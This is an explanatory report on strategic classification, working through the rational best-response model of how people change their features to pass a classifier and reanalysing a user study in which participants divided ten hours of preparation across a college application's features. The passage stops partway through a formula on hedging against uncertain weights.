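# Do people game classifiers as the rational best-response model predicts? The experimental evidence

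## What the rational model predicts

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. A classifier here is any rule that accepts or rejects people based on measurements, such as a bank's credit model, an admissions formula, or software that screens job applications. People who know or can guess what the rule measures may try to change those measurements. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so it is a useful predictor until parents learn about it and start buying books just to improve their child's chances of admission.

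An institution that wants its classifier to withstand gaming has to predict how people will respond to it. Nearly all of the literature assumes that each person finds the change that would get them accepted with the least effort or expense, makes it if acceptance is worth more to them than that, and otherwise changes nothing. Podimata's March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, finds only a few exceptions. The assumption comes from economics, and even Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), who want to replace it in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, grant that it is mathematically convenient. Testing whether it describes real people requires working out what a rational person would do in a given case, down to the number of points.

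### One applicant, one rule

Suppose a classifier scores a college applicant on two features, or measured attributes. The applicant has 40 points out of 100 for the résumé and 60 for the cover letter. (These two values come from an experiment in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, by Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024); the rest of the example is illustrative.) A feature's weight is how much each point of it adds to the total score. If the résumé has weight 0.8 and the cover letter 0.2, the applicant's score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. The college accepts anyone with a score of at least 60, so this applicant is 16 points short.

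Many combinations of the two features give a score of exactly 60, such as a résumé and cover letter that both score 60, or a résumé that scores 50 with a perfect cover letter. These combinations form the decision boundary, which for a linear rule like this one is a straight line on a graph with the two features as axes.

Manipulation here means any change of features made to obtain a better decision, including through honest work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes gaming from self-improvement. A student, for example, can raise a test score by copying the answers or by learning the material. The difference matters a great deal to the college, but less for predicting what the applicant does, because an applicant who cares only about getting in will choose whichever takes less money, time or effort. The money, time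 or effort required is called the manipulation cost, and some versions of the model add a budget, which limits how much of it a person can bear.

### Reward minus cost

Hardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game with two moves. A player named Jury publishes a classifier f. A player named Contestant, who knows f, then changes the original features x into some new features y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises

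f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. This maximising choice is the best response. Going from rejected to accepted is worth 2 on this scale, so Contestant looks for the cheapest point that f accepts and moves there if the cost is strictly below 2. Someone whom the classifier already accepts stays put, and so does someone for whom the cost and the gain are exactly equal. The number 2 has no significance of its own. Later papers write the reward as a free quantity, and Ebrahimi and colleagues add the budget as a further condition.

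The reward is all or nothing, so an applicant who works to raise their score from 44 to 59 gets the same result as one who stays at 44. Most of the model's more precise predictions depend on this feature of classification and would disappear if the college rewarded applicants in proportion to their scores.

### The cheapest way to the boundary

Finding the best response requires a cost function. A common choice is squared distance, where adding d₁ points to the résumé and d₂ to the cover letter costs d₁² + d₂². One point costs 1 unit, and ten points on the same feature cost 100. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that change the data they predict, defends this shape with the example of a loan applicant's income. A second job will raise it somewhat, but raising it a lot is very hard.

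Our applicant wants to minimize the cost d₁² + d₂² while closing the gap, so that 0.8d₁ + 0.2d₂ = 16. The marginal cost of a change grows with its size and equals 2d₁ for the résumé and 2d₂ for the cover letter. If one feature adds more score per unit of marginal cost than the other, the applicant can lower the total cost by shifting a little effort to it. At the minimum, these ratios are equal, so 0.8/(2d₁) = 0.2/(2d₂) and d₁ = 4d₂. The changes are in the same ratio as the weights, which means the applicant moves along the weight vector, perpendicular to the boundary.

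The size of the move follows from the gap. Put d₁ = 0.8k and d₂ = 0.2k. The score then rises by (0.8² + 0.2²)k = 0.68k, and this has to equal 16, so k is about 23.5. In general:

change in features = weights × (threshold − current score) ÷ (squared length of the weight vector),

where the squared length is just the sum of the squared weights. Here the résumé gains 18.8 points and the cover letter 4.7, and the applicant ends at about (58.8, 64.7) with a score of 60, having paid 376 units. (Lemma 1 in the preprint by Ebrahimi and colleagues divides by the length of the vector instead of its square. That formula reaches the boundary only for weights of unit length, and would leave this applicant at 57.2, still rejected. A later proof in the same paper uses the correct expression.)

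Suppose now that acceptance is worth 600 units. The table sets the best response beside some other things the applicant might do.

| What the applicant does | Résumé | Cover letter | Final score | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | +18.8 | +4.7 | 60 | 376 | 224 |
| Works on the résumé only | +20 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 200 |
| Raises both equally | +16 | +16 | 60 | 512 | 88 |
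| Right proportions, goes too far | +22 | +5.5 | 62.7 | 514 | 86 |
| Right proportions, stops short | +15.5 | +3.9 | 57.2 | 256 | −256 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Some mistakes lose the applicant much more than others. Ignoring the cover letter loses only about a tenth of the available gain, so an applicant has little reason to look for the exact optimum. A researcher who counts only exact optima as rational will therefore classify people who lost almost nothing as irrational. Stopping three points short is the only response in the table that is much worse than doing nothing.

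### Other costs, other answers

The four-to-one split depends on the squared cost. Under a linear cost, each point costs the same as the last, as each additional book does in the admissions example. If the cost per point is also the same for both features, a point on the résumé adds 0.8 to the score and a point on the cover letter adds 0.2, however far the résumé has already moved. The applicant therefore puts all the effort into the résumé and ends at (60, 60). Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that, in general, the best response under linear costs puts all effort into the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost.

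Linear costs also mean that a small change in relative costs can change the prediction sharply. If a résumé point costs slightly less than four times as much as a cover-letter point, the applicant still puts all the effort into the résumé. If it costs slightly more than that, the effort shifts to the cover letter. But closing the gap with the cover letter alone would take 80 points, and our applicant has only 40 left before the top of the scale. The best plan is to gain those 40, which add 8 to the score, and get the other 8 from ten résumé points.

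With squared costs, the best response changes more smoothly as prices change. Suppose each feature has its own price, so that the cost is 4d₁² + d₂². The applicant should then raise each feature in proportion to its weight divided by its price, which is 0.8/4 for the résumé and 0.2/1 for the cover letter. These ratios are equal, so the best response is to raise both features by 16 points. Under equal prices, the same even split costs 36 per cent more than necessary. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from an even split alone whether the applicant avoided the arithmetic or solved the problem correctly.

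Some features, such as date of birth, cannot be changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that models usually represent this by giving changes to those features an infinite cost. Other features can change in only one direction, such as the number of loans a person has taken out in the past.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use a version of the model without a reward, in which the agent has a fixed budget of effort and seeks the best outcome it can achieve with it. They note that the two formulations are in a sense equivalent, since for any cost per unit of effort, some budget produces the same behaviour. But if the outcome is the score itself, the agent always spends the whole budget and has no threshold at which to stop.

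### Who moves, in what proportions, and where they stop

For an applicant facing a threshold, the model makes three predictions, and a person can satisfy any of them while violating the others.

One prediction concerns who changes anything at all. With a reward of 600, our applicant should move only if the cost, which is the gap squared divided by 0.68, is less than 600. This limits the gap to about 20.2 points, so applicants who start between roughly 39.8 and 60 should move. Everyone else should stay where they are, because applicants above that band are already accepted and for those below it getting in costs more than the reward. A tight budget narrows the band further, since an applicant who cannot afford to close the whole gap should not move at all. Recent theory still relies on this condition. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), an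 agent acts only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the reward. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the same band for a single score.

Over-reaction at this stage means making an effort when the best response is to make none, as when someone polishes a résumé that is already safely above the threshold or hopelessly below it. Under-reaction means making no effort when inside the band. Giving up is not in itself irrational. The rational model predicts that people who see themselves just below the threshold will make small adjustments and that those far below it will make no effort, although Lv and colleagues cite loan applicants who behave this way as an example of what the conventional model leaves out. Giving up is evidence against the model only if the person was close enough to the threshold for effort to be worthwhile.

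How someone who moves divides their effort between features is a separate question. For a fixed total, over-investing in one feature means under-investing in another, so an error in the division is specific to particular features rather than a general over-reaction. The applicant in the table who works only on the résumé over-invests in it by a little over a point. The one who raises both features equally over-invests in the cover letter by more than eleven points. Both applicants are accepted, so acceptances alone don't reveal either error.

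The best response stops exactly on the boundary, because going beyond it does not increase the reward. Overshooting means going further than needed, and undershooting means trying to reach the boundary but stopping short. The table shows why the two should be treated separately. An applicant who overshoots by 2.7 points spends 138 units unnecessarily, while one who undershoots by 2.8 points loses the entire reward. A person with any doubt about the exact boundary would therefore be sensible to aim past it, so overshooting is weak evidence of irrationality unless the person knew where the boundary was.

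So a report that people "over-react" to a classifier could mean that too many of them try to game it, that they put too much effort into its most prominent feature, or that they change their features more than they should. These errors have different causes and may have opposite consequences for the institution.

A wrong split and an undershoot can also both result from misperceived weights. For example, an applicant who wrongly believes that both features count equally sees a score of 50, adds 10 points to each feature and finishes with a true score of 54.

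### What a test needs to hold fixed

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that if everyone either moves exactly to the boundary or does not move, people should pile up at the threshold and leave an empty stretch just below it. This discontinuity remains even when costs differ between people. American credit scores from 2003 do not show this pattern. They run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but the distribution has no visible break at 620.

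This is decent evidence that borrowers as a group were not best-responding to a cutoff at 620, but poor evidence about why. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that lenders may have looked at other features and used different cutoffs. Their example of New York's high-school exit exams is more informative. Until a grading reform around 2012, the distribution of scores did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers who knew the cutoffs and controlled the marks were raising students just over them. After the reform the jumps disappeared. Sharp bunching seems to happen when somebody knows the rule and can set the score precisely. Students can't control their scores that precisely by studying, so their failure to land exactly on the cutoff is little evidence about their reasoning.

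To test the reasoning, a researcher has to know the rule and know that the subjects know it, because someone who divides effort badly under a secret rule may be responding optimally to a wrong guess about it. Outside the laboratory, people mostly do not know the rule. Podimata calls full information a useful assumption that is far from the truth, and Kehrenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to respond to a few summary facts about a model than to its exact parameters.

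The researcher also has to know the costs, as the even split showed. Experimenters can set them, for instance by fixing how many points an hour of work yields. In ordinary life a person's costs are private, and almost any behaviour is a best response under some set of costs.

The starting point also matters, because an applicant observed at exactly 60 may have made a perfect best response or may have been there all along. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) lists among the usual assumptions that a detour never costs less than the direct route. Squared distance violates this assumption, because moving twenty points at once costs 400, while two moves of ten cost 200 in total. The predictions hold only if the cost is measured from the original features, so researchers who let people adjust repeatedly have to state the point from which they measure it.

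The task a study sets determines which predictions it can test. If subjects get a fixed budget and are told to score as high as possible, they have no threshold to stop at and hardly any decision to make about whether to try, so the study can test only the predicted proportions. The natural measure is then the score shortfall, which is the best score attainable with the budget minus the score the subject reached. With a budget of 100 units and squared costs, our applicant could gain 8.2 points by following the weights and 7.1 by splitting the budget evenly, a shortfall of little more than one point.

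## How people divide effort when they are shown the rule

In September 2024, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked 100 Americans to advise a family member on preparing a college application. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each participant saw the classifier's true feature weights and had ten hours to divide among the features.

The researchers chose the rule, the costs and the starting point themselves, so they could calculate the best answer. Participants had to spend the whole budget and had no threshold to reach, so the results only show how people divide their effort.

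### Ten hours for a college application

Participants read that an AI system predicts college admissions and had to use the ten hours to make a favourable prediction more likely. A bar chart showed the weight of each feature, and the system used exactly those weights.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the task. Two versions had only a résumé, starting at 40 points out of 100, and a cover letter, starting at 60. The other two added an interview, starting at 60, and a LinkedIn profile, starting at 65. In each pair, one version was "balanced", with bars of similar length, and the other was "unbalanced", with features of differing importance.

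Preparation had diminishing returns. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each hour after that by 1 point. No feature could reach the maximum of 100, since even ten hours on the LinkedIn profile would bring it to 97.

Participants were paid $16 an hour for a survey that took about five and a half minutes, or roughly $1.50 each. Quotas matched the sample to the US population on education and gender, but the 2024 preprint mentions no bonus for a good answer, so a participant who cared only about the money had no reason to do any arithmetic. Each person also made just one decision, with no feedback, so the results show only first attempts at an unfamiliar problem. Applicants working on their own behalf might well take more care.

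### Working out the best plan

Each hour spent on a feature adds no more than the previous hour on that feature, so a person can find the best plan simply by giving each hour in turn to whichever feature would add most to the total score.

Take the unbalanced version with two features, and call the résumé's weight w and the cover letter's 1 − w. The first four résumé hours add 5w each to the score, the next four add 2.5w, and later ones add w. The first four cover-letter hours add 5(1 − w) each. Hours five to eight on the résumé are therefore better than starting on the cover letter if

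2.5w > 5(1 − w), which means w > 2/3.

A ninth résumé hour is worse than starting on the cover letter if

w < 5(1 − w), which means w < 5/6.

Between these limits, the best plan is 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the cover letter, which Ebrahimi and colleagues count as the correct answer. In an appendix, they give the two-feature rule weights of 0.78 for the résumé and 0.22 for the cover letter, well within the limits. With these weights, an hour on the résumé adds 3.9 points to the score at first, then 1.95, then 0.78, while an early hour on the cover letter adds 1.1.

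According to the same appendix, this schedule of hours resembles the squared costs common in the theory, with the cover letter's cost coefficient 0.85 times the résumé's. Under such a squared cost, the best response raises each feature in proportion to its weight divided by its cost coefficient. That ratio is 0.78 to about 0.26, or three to one, which matches the 30 and 10 points gained from 8 and 2 hours. So the task is a reasonable stand-in for the textbook problem, with a cost function that a person can read in a few lines.

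Many more plans are optimal in the balanced versions. With two equally weighted features, the best plan puts four full-rate hours into each and the remaining two hours anywhere, so every split from 4/6 to 6/4 gets the same score. With four equal features, sixteen hours are available at the full rate and participants have only ten to spend, so any plan that puts no more than four hours into each feature is optimal.

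In the unbalanced version with four features, the best plan is to spend 8 hours on the interview, divide the other 2 in any way between the résumé and the cover letter, and spend none on the LinkedIn profile. This plan is best only if the interview's weight is between two and five times that of the résumé, which has the same weight as the cover letter.

An even split is optimal in both balanced versions, so a participant who divided the hours equally without looking at the chart would have got full marks in those versions but failed in both unbalanced ones.

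### What a wrong answer costs

The table uses the weights 0.78 and 0.22. The starting score is 44.4, and the best plan raises it to 70.

| Hours on résumé / cover letter | Résumé points gained | Cover-letter points gained | Final score | Score shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 (best) | 30 | 10 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 10 / 0 | 32 | 0 | 69.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 / 3 | 27.5 | 15 | 69.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 / 4 | 25 | 20 | 68.3 | 1.7 |
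| 5 / 5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 66.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 / 8 | 10 | 30 | 58.8 | 11.2 |

Someone who splits the ten hours evenly misplaces three of them but still gets 88 per cent of the available improvement. Someone who ignores the cover letter gets 97.5 per cent. Giving the résumé two hours too few loses nearly three times as much improvement as giving it two hours too many. The hours taken from the résumé would have added 1.95 points each, while the cover-letter hours that replace them add only 1.1 each.

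The errors look larger in hours than in points. How much the points matter depends on the admission cutoff, but participants faced none, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to pursue the last point or two. The appendix sets the decision boundary at a score of 70, exactly what the best plan achieves. If a college had used that cutoff, every other plan in the table would have led to rejection, including the one that misses by 0.6 points. With a cutoff of 66, even people who split their hours equally would have been admitted.

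For four unbalanced features, illustrative weights of 0.5 for the interview, 0.2 each for the résumé and cover letter, and 0.1 for LinkedIn would fit the stated optimum. The best plan would then add 17 points, and splitting the hours evenly would add 12.5, about a quarter less. Moving an hour from the cover letter to LinkedIn would lower the score by half a point.

### How many people found it

Most people chose an optimal plan when the weights were balanced, but most did not when the weights were unbalanced. The last column below shows how many whole-hour plans are optimal, as a rough guide to how easily someone could choose one by chance.

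| Version | Participants | Optimal | Everything in one feature | Other sub-optimal | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, balanced | 27 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 3 of 11 |
| Four features, balanced | 25 | 14 | 1 | 10 | 68 of 286 |
| Two features, unbalanced | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 1 of 11 |
| Four features, unbalanced | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 3 of 286 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people perform worse as the task becomes more complex, whether through more features or unequal weights. The average score shortfall also grows with complexity. Going from two features to four increases it with both equal and unequal weights, but by almost twice as much when the weights are unequal.

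The difference in results between balanced and unbalanced weights is far too large to come from chance differences between the groups, but it is less clear that complexity is the cause. People who split their hours evenly whatever the chart looks like would all be optimal in the balanced versions and none would be in the unbalanced ones, even if they found every version equally easy. Some participants missed the optimum in the balanced versions, so not everyone split their hours evenly. Still, we can't tell from this comparison which people struggled with unequal weights and which never used the weights.

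The evidence on the number of features is weaker because the groups are so small. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The result is about 14 per cent for the fall from 21 of 27 to 14 of 25, and 19 per cent for the fall from 5 of 24 to 1 of 24. Because both comparisons show a fall, a real effect is more likely than either figure suggests. But in the unbalanced versions, the share of plans that hit the target also fell, from one in 11 to about one in 95, so somebody choosing with the same care would have hit it less often.

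Even the five optimal answers in the unbalanced two-feature version are ambiguous, because anyone who divided the ten hours in proportion to the bars would get 7.8 and 2.2 hours, which round to the best plan. With four features, dividing the hours this way would not produce the best plan, because it would give the interview at most about seven hours and always leave some time for LinkedIn.

### Too little for the feature that counts most

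With two unbalanced features, participants planned to spend an average of just under 6 of their 10 hours on the résumé, 2.13 hours less than the optimum, and the rest on the cover letter. Everyone who missed the optimum either put all 10 hours into the résumé or put too few into it.

The average plan would have a score shortfall of 1.9 points. The participants' average shortfall must have been at least that large, because under diminishing returns a set of plans can't score higher on average than the average plan does.

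With four unbalanced features, participants on average spent 4.11 hours less on the interview than the best plan does and 1.76 hours more on the LinkedIn profile. They therefore spent about 4.4 hours on the résumé and cover letter together, compared with 2 in the best plan. Eighteen of the 24 participants spent time on LinkedIn, the only feature that gets none in the best plan. Under the illustrative weights above, the average plan would lose only about 2 of the 17 available points.

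An even split would put 3 hours too few into the most important feature in the two-feature version and 5.5 too few in the four-feature version, and would give LinkedIn 2.5 hours too many. In each case, the participants' average error was 70 to 75 per cent as large. On average they took account of the weights, but much less than they should have.

However, the same averages could come from a group that all leaned moderately towards an even split or from a few careful people mixed with many careless ones. People who ignored the task and entered random numbers would also divide the hours evenly on average. The best plan gives the main feature 8 of the 10 hours, which leaves far more room to err below than above, and gives LinkedIn zero, so any error there must be too high. The individual allocations would help to distinguish these explanations, but the preprint reports only counts and averages.

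The averages also don't show which piece of information people misused. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider most of the unbalanced answers consistent with misperceived weights. But the best plan also depends on the schedule of returns, and a participant could read the bars perfectly and still be reluctant to continue past the fourth hour, when the return halves. With two features, this person would use the full-rate hours on both and give the remaining two to the résumé, for a split of 6/4. With four features, they would stop the interview at 4 hours. Those errors are 2 and 4 hours, close to the observed averages of 2.13 and 4.11. This reluctance can't be the full explanation, because it wouldn't account for the time spent on LinkedIn. To separate the two mistakes, the researchers would have needed to ask people what they thought the weights were. They describe asking participants to rate their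 own understanding, trust, satisfaction and performance, and the preprint reports results only for the allocations.

A few participants instead put all their effort into one feature. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that more people did this as the number of features grew, but their table for the unbalanced versions shows three such people with two features and one with four. There are too few of them to support a claim about a type of person. In the two-feature version, they did better than most, with a shortfall of 0.6 points.

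### The pull of the lowest score

The mistakes were different in the balanced versions, where everyone who answered sub-optimally spent too much time on the résumé. It started at 40, while every other feature started at 60 or more. In the unbalanced four-feature version, participants also spent more time on average on the résumé than on the cover letter, although both had the same weight.

Under the rules of the task, a low starting score is no reason to favour a feature, because the classifier adds up the weighted features and a fifth hour on the résumé raises its score by 2.5 points whether it began at 40 or at 65. The advice makes more sense for a real application, where a reader might reject a candidate with one conspicuously weak document. Participants may have brought that experience with them, or may just have wanted to fix the worst-looking number. The mistake also makes little difference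 to the total. With four equal weights, a fifth hour on the résumé adds about 0.6 points less than an hour on a feature that still has full-rate hours left.

This pull towards the lowest score makes the unbalanced versions harder to compare. With two features, the résumé was both the most important feature and the lowest-scoring, so the pull would favour the best plan, but people still put too few hours into the résumé. With four features, the interview was the most important and the résumé still the lowest-scoring, so the pull would draw hours away from the interview. Some of the increase in the main error, from 2.13 to 4.11 hours, may come from this change rather than from the extra features. An experiment that varied the starting scores separately from the weights could show whether it does.

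### The hiring and medical tasks

All the figures above come from the 2024 preprint. Ebrahimi and colleagues also presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop that year, and a later version appeared at the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The conference's contents list on the bibliography site researchr, *fat 2025* (2025), lists it at pages 868–886 under a title ending in "Theory and User Studies".

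Lv and colleagues re-analyse what they describe as data from the 2025 version. They say that version includes controlled experiments in several settings, including hiring and medical decisions, and they name two data sets, one on job hiring and one on medical treatment. The preprint has only the college task, so this report relies on Lv and colleagues for the other two. They give little more than the subjects of those experiments, and omit the number of participants, the features, the weights, the costs and the budget.

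Lv and colleagues' summary does suggest that the data differ from those of the college task. They report that people failed to track the optimal boundary, but the college task had no boundary. They also calculate a classifier's accuracy on each data set, which requires knowing who was truly qualified. The college task doesn't record this, and everyone in a given version started from the same scores. Either the hiring and medical tasks had a different design, or Lv and colleagues added something to the data that they don't describe.

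Over-reaction and under-reaction were both reportedly frequent. Without details of the experimental design, we can't tell whether people erred in deciding whether to try, in dividing their effort or in choosing where to stop.

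## Why people spread their effort too evenly

In the allocation study, people who saw unequal weights gave too little time to the feature that counted most. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this is mainly because people misperceive the weights, acting as if the most important feature mattered less than it does. But people might also split their time evenly out of habit, work on whichever feature looks weakest, misjudge how returns fall as they spend more time on a feature, or distrust the chart. The explanation matters to anyone who publishes a scoring rule, because a clearer chart would help people who misread the weights but not people who would divide their time evenly whatever it showed.

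### Misperceived weights

Ebrahimi and colleagues borrow a formula from the psychology of risk. People often value gambles as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A probability weighting function describes this distortion, and the economist Drazen Prelec introduced a widely used one in 1998:

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ).

Here z is the true probability and p(z) is the probability the person acts on. If γ is 1, the two are equal. If γ is below 1, the curve raises probabilities below about 0.37 and lowers those above it, and the distortion grows as γ falls.

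Feature weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, so the formula can take them as inputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues put the features in order, apply the curve to the running total of their weights, and use the differences between successive results as the perceived weights. In the unbalanced version with two features, the résumé has weight 0.78 and the cover letter 0.22, so the running totals are 0.78 and 1. The curve leaves 1 unchanged, so the perceived weights are p(0.78) and 1 − p(0.78), or 0.66 and 0.34 when γ = 0.64.

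The errors put a limit on γ. Leaving the résumé after four hours makes sense only to someone who perceives its weight as less than 2/3, the limit worked out in the previous section. Setting p(0.78) equal to 2/3 gives

γ = ln(−ln(2/3)) ÷ ln(−ln 0.78) ≈ 0.65.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report γ ≤ 0.64 for two features and γ ≤ 0.55 for four. These upper limits are the least distortion that could produce the mistake in someone who gets everything else right, not estimates from fitting the curve to people's answers. Such a person would choose 6 hours for the résumé and 4 for the cover letter with any γ between about 0.26 and 0.65. The three people who put all ten hours into the résumé would need a γ above 1.2, which exaggerates large weights, and Ebrahimi and colleagues treat them as not following the curve.

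The limit also depends heavily on the order of the features. Theories of risk can order outcomes from the best payoff to the worst, but features have no natural order, and Ebrahimi and colleagues start with the most important one. If they had started with the cover letter, its perceived weight would be p(0.22), and γ would have to be below about 0.23 to produce the same mistake.

The formula has more problems when there are four features. The illustrative weights in the previous section were 0.5 for the interview, 0.2 each for the résumé and cover letter, and 0.1 for the LinkedIn profile. With γ = 0.55, the perceived weights are 0.44 for the interview, 0.13 for the résumé, 0.18 for the cover letter and 0.25 for LinkedIn. The résumé and cover letter no longer count equally, and LinkedIn counts more than either. Someone acting on these weights would spend 6 hours on the interview, 4 on LinkedIn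 and none on the other two. Participants averaged 3.9 hours on the interview, 1.8 on LinkedIn and 4.4 on the other two together.

The same γ also predicts a mistake when the four weights are equal, because the person would put 6 hours into whichever feature came last in the order. But 14 of the 25 people in that version chose an optimal plan, compared with only one of 24 in the unbalanced version. Assignment was random, so the two groups should have been similar. People may still underrate the most important feature, but this formula doesn't fit the results. Applying the curve to each weight separately and then rescaling would at least keep equal features equal.

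### A curve made for gambles

Applying the curve to feature weights is only an analogy, because the weights are certain. If a résumé has a weight of 0.78, each of its points always adds 0.78 to the score, rather than having a 78 per cent chance of counting.

Some evidence supports the analogy. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid out the contents of one random box. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50. A mirror is a weighted sum with known weights, like a classifier's score, so valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is an error.

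The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued sets in which few boxes held $25 and undervalued sets in which most did. Across all such tasks, including some with losses, the pattern was about 97 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. Making the arithmetic easier hardly changed the results, and Oprea suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly rather than the effort of doing the sums.

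Researchers dispute this interpretation. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, a re-analysis published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, attributes the similarity to the 75 per cent of subjects who got comprehension questions wrong. The other 25 per cent mostly valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual distortions with lotteries. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts the similarity but thinks it supports probability weighting because it reveals general principles of perception behind the weighting.

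The comment is the more worrying of the two for the college task. Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited from the same website as Oprea's main experiment, and they mention no bonus for good answers in their preprint. If most people who mishandle certain weights have misunderstood the task, a low γ measures confusion, and careful applicants with a real admission at stake might be much less confused.

### Splitting evenly

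People who have to divide something among several options often give each about the same amount. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some investors divide their retirement contributions equally among whatever funds their plan offers. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, a study of American workplace pensions, describes a milder version, in which people pick some of the funds and split their money evenly among those. Spreading money between funds can be sensible because it reduces risk, but spreading hours between features has no such benefit when the weights are known.

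Fox, Ratner and Lieb found the same habit outside investing, when people divided money among beneficiaries and when they chose several items from a menu (*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, 2005). What counts as an even split depends on how people group the options, so regrouping them changes the allocation. The effect was weaker in people with relevant experience or strong preferences. One of these experiments may not be robust. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect of how candy was distributed among bowls in three experiments with 300 participants (*Partition dependence in consumer choice*), though they don't question the phenomenon in general.

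Splitting effort equally would succeed in both balanced versions of the college task and fail in both unbalanced ones, whether or not participants understood the chart. The results roughly matched this pattern.

But people did not split evenly on average. In both unbalanced versions, the averages were 25 to 30 per cent of the way from an even split to the best plan. (These percentages are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the preprint.)

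The LinkedIn hours look most like equal splitting. If the published average covers all 24 participants, the 18 who spent any time on LinkedIn averaged about 2.3 hours each, close to the 2.5 hours of an equal split. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated LinkedIn's weight or disliked leaving any feature untouched.

The two-feature average is harder to interpret because the preprint doesn't specify which people it includes. Five people gave the résumé 8 hours and three gave it all 10. If the average of 5.87 hours covers everyone, the other 16 must have averaged only 4.4, which means they spent more time on the cover letter than on a feature more than three times as important. Equal splitting doesn't predict that, and misperception does only if the distortion is extreme. If the average covers only those 16, it is close to the 6 hours that misperceived weights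 predict, and the group as a whole went about 60 per cent of the way from an equal split to the best plan.

### Weak spots and falling returns

At its strongest, the pull towards the lowest-scoring feature would lead people to aim for equal final scores. With two features, 8 hours on the résumé raise it from 40 to 70, and 2 hours on the cover letter raise it from 60 to 70. This is the best plan in the unbalanced version, so some of the five correct answers may have come from people who ignored the weights and just evened out the scores. In the balanced version, the same plan puts too much time into the résumé, as did every wrong answer there.

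With four features, bringing all the scores to the same level, 67, takes 6.8 hours on the résumé, 1.4 each on the interview and cover letter, and 0.4 on LinkedIn. Evening out the scores fits the extra résumé hours in the balanced version. In the unbalanced version, it would help explain why the interview got fewer hours, but not why LinkedIn, which starts highest, got more.

Misjudging the returns could cause errors in either direction. Someone who overlooks that the return halves after the fourth hour will put all ten hours into the most important feature. Someone who is too discouraged by the halving will stop working on it after four hours. With two unbalanced features, this leads to the 6/4 split described earlier, which misperceived weights would also produce.

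The table shows the hours each explanation predicts in its pure form. The misperception row uses the Prelec curve with γ = 0.55 and the most important feature first. The last column gives numbers for the interview, the résumé and cover letter together, and LinkedIn, in that order.

| Explanation | Two balanced | Four balanced | Two unbalanced (résumé / cover letter) | Four unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
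| Best plan | 4 to 6 on each | At most 4 on each | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Misperceived weights | Optimal | 6 on one feature | 6 / 4 | 6 / 0 / 4 |
| Equal splitting | Optimal | Optimal | 5 / 5 | 2.5 / 5 / 2.5 |
| Evening out the scores | 8 on the résumé | 6.8 on the résumé | 8 / 2 | 1.4 / 8.2 / 0.4 |
| Leaving after four hours | Optimal | Optimal | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 / 0 |
| Observed | 21 of 27 optimal, errors favour résumé | 14 of 25 optimal, errors favour résumé | 5.9 / 4.1 on average | 3.9 / 4.4 / 1.8 on average |

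No single row matches all four columns. Leaving after four hours comes closest on the most important feature in both unbalanced versions, but it predicts no time for LinkedIn and no preference for the résumé in the balanced versions. A mixture of people who leave too early, people who split evenly and a few who fix the lowest score would fit reasonably well, but so would other mixtures, because there are only a few averages to match.

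### Hedging against a wrong chart

Participants read that the chart showed how the system weighted each feature. Some may not have believed this, in which case spreading their effort could have been rational.

Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, work out what such a person should do. Their applicant knows how many points they are short but is unsure of the weights, and looks for the cheapest change that will succeed with, say, 90 per cent probability. The work is theoretical and has no human subjects. If the cost is the straight-line distance moved and the doubts about different features are independent, the best effort on a feature is proportional to

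expected weight ÷ (k₁ + k₂ × variance of the weight),

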